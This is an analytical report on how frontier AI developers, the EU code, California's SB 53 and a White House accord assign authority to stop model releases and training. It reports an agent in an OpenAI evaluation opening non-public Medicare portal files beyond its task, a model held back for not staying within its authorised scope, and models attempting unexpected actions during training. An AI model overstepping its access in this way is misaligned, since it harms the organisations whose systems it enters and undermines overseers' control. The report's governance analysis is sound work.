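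The Department of Finance believes that giving the CAIO role to the accountable official, who is on the risk side, provides strong accountability but can lead to excessive caution. An insurer that uses AI to reject claims should probably accept that danger, because its business managers already have strong reasons to look for savings. It can limit the harm to useful projects by letting staff use approved low-risk tools without asking the risk officer each time.

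The Department of Finance itself had a committee co-chaired by two accountable officials. A committee is slow, and it can also disappear in a reorganisation. IP Australia's AI policy gave duties to an interim committee that stopped operating in November 2025, and the agency had not updated the policy when the auditors reported. An organisation that chooses a committee should name a person to take over its duties if it closes.

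Giving each use of AI its own owner scales better than making a single executive responsible for all of them. Suppose a bank has 200 uses of AI, 15 of which could seriously harm customers, and each use needs one day of review a year. One person reviewing them all would need 200 days, nearly a full working year. If each owner reviews their own use, the central risk team can spend three days rechecking each of the 15 dangerous ones, or 45 days in total. This works only if the owners classify their uses honestly, so the team should also recheck a random sample of the 185 uses that owners called safe.

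The number of employees is a poor guide to which arrangement an organisation needs. A debt collector with 60 staff that uses AI to decide whom to sue needs an independent risk official more than a builder with 5,000 staff that uses it to write meeting notes does. If the debt collector cannot afford to employ one, it can pay an outside reviewer for a few days a year and give that person the right to take objections to the owners. The builder can leave responsibility for AI with its CIO for now, but should reconsider before it lets AI choose which job applicants to interview or decide whether a crane is safe to use.

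## Who can stop a release at a frontier AI developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, need firmer rules than a company that makes meeting-notes software, because one release can give millions of people access to a dangerous capability. At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether to release a model on the advice of their own staff, and directors have some power to intervene. But one of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so release controls alone could not have prevented it.

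### Anthropic's two signatures

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's own experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The experts collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders, and send it with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

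The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the CEO and the RSO. Read literally, it lets either of them stop a release by refusing to approve it, although the RSO would be refusing the person who runs the company.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, normally receive the report after the decision. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create. This exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could use that argument for almost any release. But the RSO also decides how to interpret the policy, and so could in effect decide whether the board gets a vote.

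Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, either to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. A director can receive complaints about the RSO. The board gets quarterly updates on all these reports. This channel is for breaches, so it is less useful to a researcher who thinks a release is dangerous even though everyone has followed the procedure. She can comment on the draft report, and at least 200 employees see the final version without redactions.

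Outside checks on Anthropic are limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and omits important information from its public version. Since April, the Trust can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

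The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI (unrelated to the Australian government site of that name). Since February 2026, the firmest commitment to delay has applied when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the change weakens the RSO, who now has to argue for a pause instead of relying on a rule.

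### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject the advice. The group therefore has less formal power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval Anthropic's policy requires.

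OpenAI's board has a clearer power to intervene than Anthropic's. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. OpenAI (2025) said the committee has "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The committee oversees "major" releases, so its power depends partly on who decides which releases are major and how early the directors hear about them.

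OpenAI has reorganised the staff who supply the evidence. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI's safety leader left in July 2026 and the safety department began reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The company's chief research officer said this would give safety engineers a say earlier in a model's development. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains. The dispute matters because the quality of the tests limits how well the advisory group can do its job.

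The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The advisory group and the board committee both still had roles in November.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" for a dangerous capability needs a response plan. Bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a Google compliance council review and approve the plan. A group may be harder for one executive to push aside than an individual. But the words "such as" leave open which body must approve the plan, and an outsider cannot tell who would settle a disagreement between councils.

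| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts | Safety and preparedness staff | Staff who test for alert thresholds |
| Who recommends | No separate body; colleagues comment on the draft | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a designated person | One or more councils |
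| Who can overrule | Board and Trust, where their approval is required | Board committee can delay a release | Not specified |
| Who hears a complaint | RSO, another executive or a director | Staff who handle OpenAI's policy for raising concerns | Not specified |

### Four responsibilities in the EU's code

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, commits signatories to assign four responsibilities for "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks such as loss of control over a model.

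The legal scholar Jonas Schuett had already proposed a similar division in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which applies the three lines model to AI companies.

| Responsibility in the code | Who could hold it | Place in the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages the risks | A board committee or another independent body | Above all three |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products, and their managers | First |
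| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | Head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate | Third, plus outsiders |

A company that adopts this arrangement can presume it has met this part of the code, but it may choose a different arrangement. Signatories also commit to giving the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

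The most demanding condition is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run the research that creates it. OpenAI would not meet this condition if it made its vice president of research and safety responsible for monitoring, but it could give that responsibility to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2024, when it appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). A research leader understands the models better than most risk managers could, but also has a reason to want the research to continue.

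OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is the company's public summary for the EU code. It makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for oversight in the EU. It does not identify who holds the other three responsibilities, or specify whether the Irish directors can delay a European release that executives in San Francisco have approved. Without that power, their review would fall short of effective challenge.

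### What an internal auditor would do

Internal audit, the third line, is the least developed of the three at AI companies. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that auditors who report to the board could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

An internal auditor at OpenAI could review the last ten releases without repeating the tests for dangerous capabilities. She could check whether the Safety Advisory Group saw all the results, whether the safeguards it recommended were working on launch day, and whether anyone recorded the reason for rejecting its advice. She could also trace a few incidents from the first alert to the end of the response. Anthropic's annual procedural review covers some of this, but a reviewer who visits once a year will hear less from staff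 than an auditor who works there.

Schuett accepts that internal audit may not be enough. Few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and an auditor whose career depends on the executives she examines may go easy on them. His case also relies on practice in other industries rather than evidence from AI companies. In 2012, JPMorgan had an independent unit to review its models and still approved a faulty one. But an audit function would be cheap for a company that spends billions on computing, and it would give the board information that does not go through the chief executive.

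### What California requires

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe their internal governance and how they use outside assessors. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law does not prescribe who decides on a release or require an independent audit. A company could comply by publishing a framework in which the chief executive decides alone, and then following it. Publication still helps, because a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law as well as a promise.

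SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report a danger, and to share these reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers physical injury and catastrophic risk, so it leaves out many incidents that an affected organisation would want to know about.

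### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back.

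This is good evidence that test results can change a decision at OpenAI, even when delay costs money. The company kept releasing models, since its *Safety* news page lists a late-October system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series.

The delay is weaker evidence about who has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether the advisory group recommended the delay, whether the chief executive needed persuading, or whether the board committee stepped in. If they all agreed, the case does not show what happens when they disagree. Australia's prime minister had also accused OpenAI of a serious safety failure five days before the report, so the company may have been more cautious than it would have been otherwise.

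### Eighty-three days to an email

That accusation concerned a model in internal use. As part of an evaluation, OpenAI had asked an agent to research spending on medicine. In June, the agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages that the Australian government released in November.

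| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains the non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | The agency's head of cybersecurity warns its technology executives |
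| 15 September | The agency reports the incident to the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. Press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give 84 because they count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI did not know what had happened for up to 54 of those days, and then someone at the company knew for at least 29 days while the Australian government did not.

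OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

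OpenAI already had a written process for such cases. In the Frontier Governance Framework, published three weeks before the breach, it described an incident plan under which staff judge how severe an incident is, notify "appropriate internal teams" and consider whether to contact anyone outside. The security team evidently completed the first step by recording the incident. The public accounts do not establish

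- who received the security team's finding in August, and how severe they judged it to be
- whether the Safety Advisory Group, the board committee or the chief executive knew before the email went out
- who approved the email and chose a public address for it
- whether anyone at OpenAI argued for telling Australia sooner.

The answers would help show what went wrong. If senior executives heard from the security team in August and waited, the problem was their judgement. If the finding never left the security team, nobody responsible for government relations could act on it, and the company needs a better way to pass on bad news. Kwon's remark about a technical matter fits the second explanation somewhat better, but doesn't prove it.

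The government's handling was also slow. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, and Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said it attracted hoaxes. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the first contact with her to the week after the email. But the nine days it took an unexpected message to reach the prime minister's office are easier to defend than the 29 days OpenAI took to send the email after a record was confirmed, especially since OpenAI could have telephoned.

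On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* that any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate. The company will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer.

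Publication can have a longer deadline, because announcing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, but the organisation that owns the system needs to hear sooner because only it can make the repair. Kwon later promised immediate notice to those affected, and OpenAI should set a separate deadline for that notice, measured in hours. SB 53 would probably not have covered the incident, because nobody was hurt and it does not clearly fit the law's other categories.

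The case also shows why someone needs the power to stop training and internal tests, not only releases. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of a public model, and a launch committee would have had no reason to look at it. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

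### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking
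2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has faults corrected
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training as well as releases, so it is relevant to the Medicare case. Its best feature is that auditors report to directors, as Schuett recommends, so a chief executive cannot easily keep a bad result from the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

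The main weakness is that nobody in these four layers has an explicit power to stop a release. A committee can "ensure" that the company fixes a fault before or after a release. There is also no common auditor or agreed testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet and develop standards, but until they do, one could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could say they had kept their word.

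The external auditor is the larger addition for OpenAI, which already had an independent board committee. Anthropic already planned outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and its rules for choosing reviewers are stricter than the accord's. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

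In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could hear about a problem while staff were still arguing over it, whereas an ordinary auditor mostly reads what the company chooses to write down. If an evaluator had been sitting with OpenAI's security team in August, she might have asked who was going to tell Australia. But people who share an office with a team for a year can adopt its assumptions, as can happen to validators who help repair a bank's models. The value of the pledges will depend on whether the companies can remove an evaluator who annoys them, and whether she can speak publicly without their consent.

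Insiders will always notice trouble sooner than outsiders. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged a training incident in September within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion may arrive 37 days after the directors first see the report, which is too late for an emergency stop.

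In the Medicare case, however, insiders' knowledge and ability to act quickly did not lead to a prompt warning. Insiders also have more to lose from bad news, because delaying a major model may cost their employer a great deal of money and many of them own shares in the company.

A member of staff on duty should be able to stop a training run or an agent at once, without asking anyone whose targets depend on that work. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads, but the usefulness of such a tool depends on the authority of the person using it. Restarting the run or releasing the model can usually wait for approval from someone independent, because a week's delay rarely does as much harm as a dangerous release.

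A second veto could stop more unsafe releases, but it would also delay more safe ones. Suppose executives consider 20 releases, two of them unsafe, and stop half of the unsafe ones while wrongly delaying 10% of the safe ones. On average, they release one unsafe model and delay 1.8 safe ones. If an equally good and fully independent evaluator can also block a release, an average of 0.5 unsafe models get out and about 3.4 safe ones are delayed. That seems worthwhile if the danger is catastrophic and the delays are short. But most of the benefit disappears if the evaluator sees only the evidence that persuaded the executives.

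Access to raw test results and incident logs therefore matters as much as the veto. Governments may be better placed than private auditors to insist on this access, since they don't depend on the companies for income. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

A board committee can test whether its company would tell it about a problem, even without new laws. It could have an outside evaluator plant a realistic but harmless incident that appears to affect another organisation, and time how long the news takes to reach the directors and the person who would make the decision. OpenAI's committee could compare that time with 29 days.
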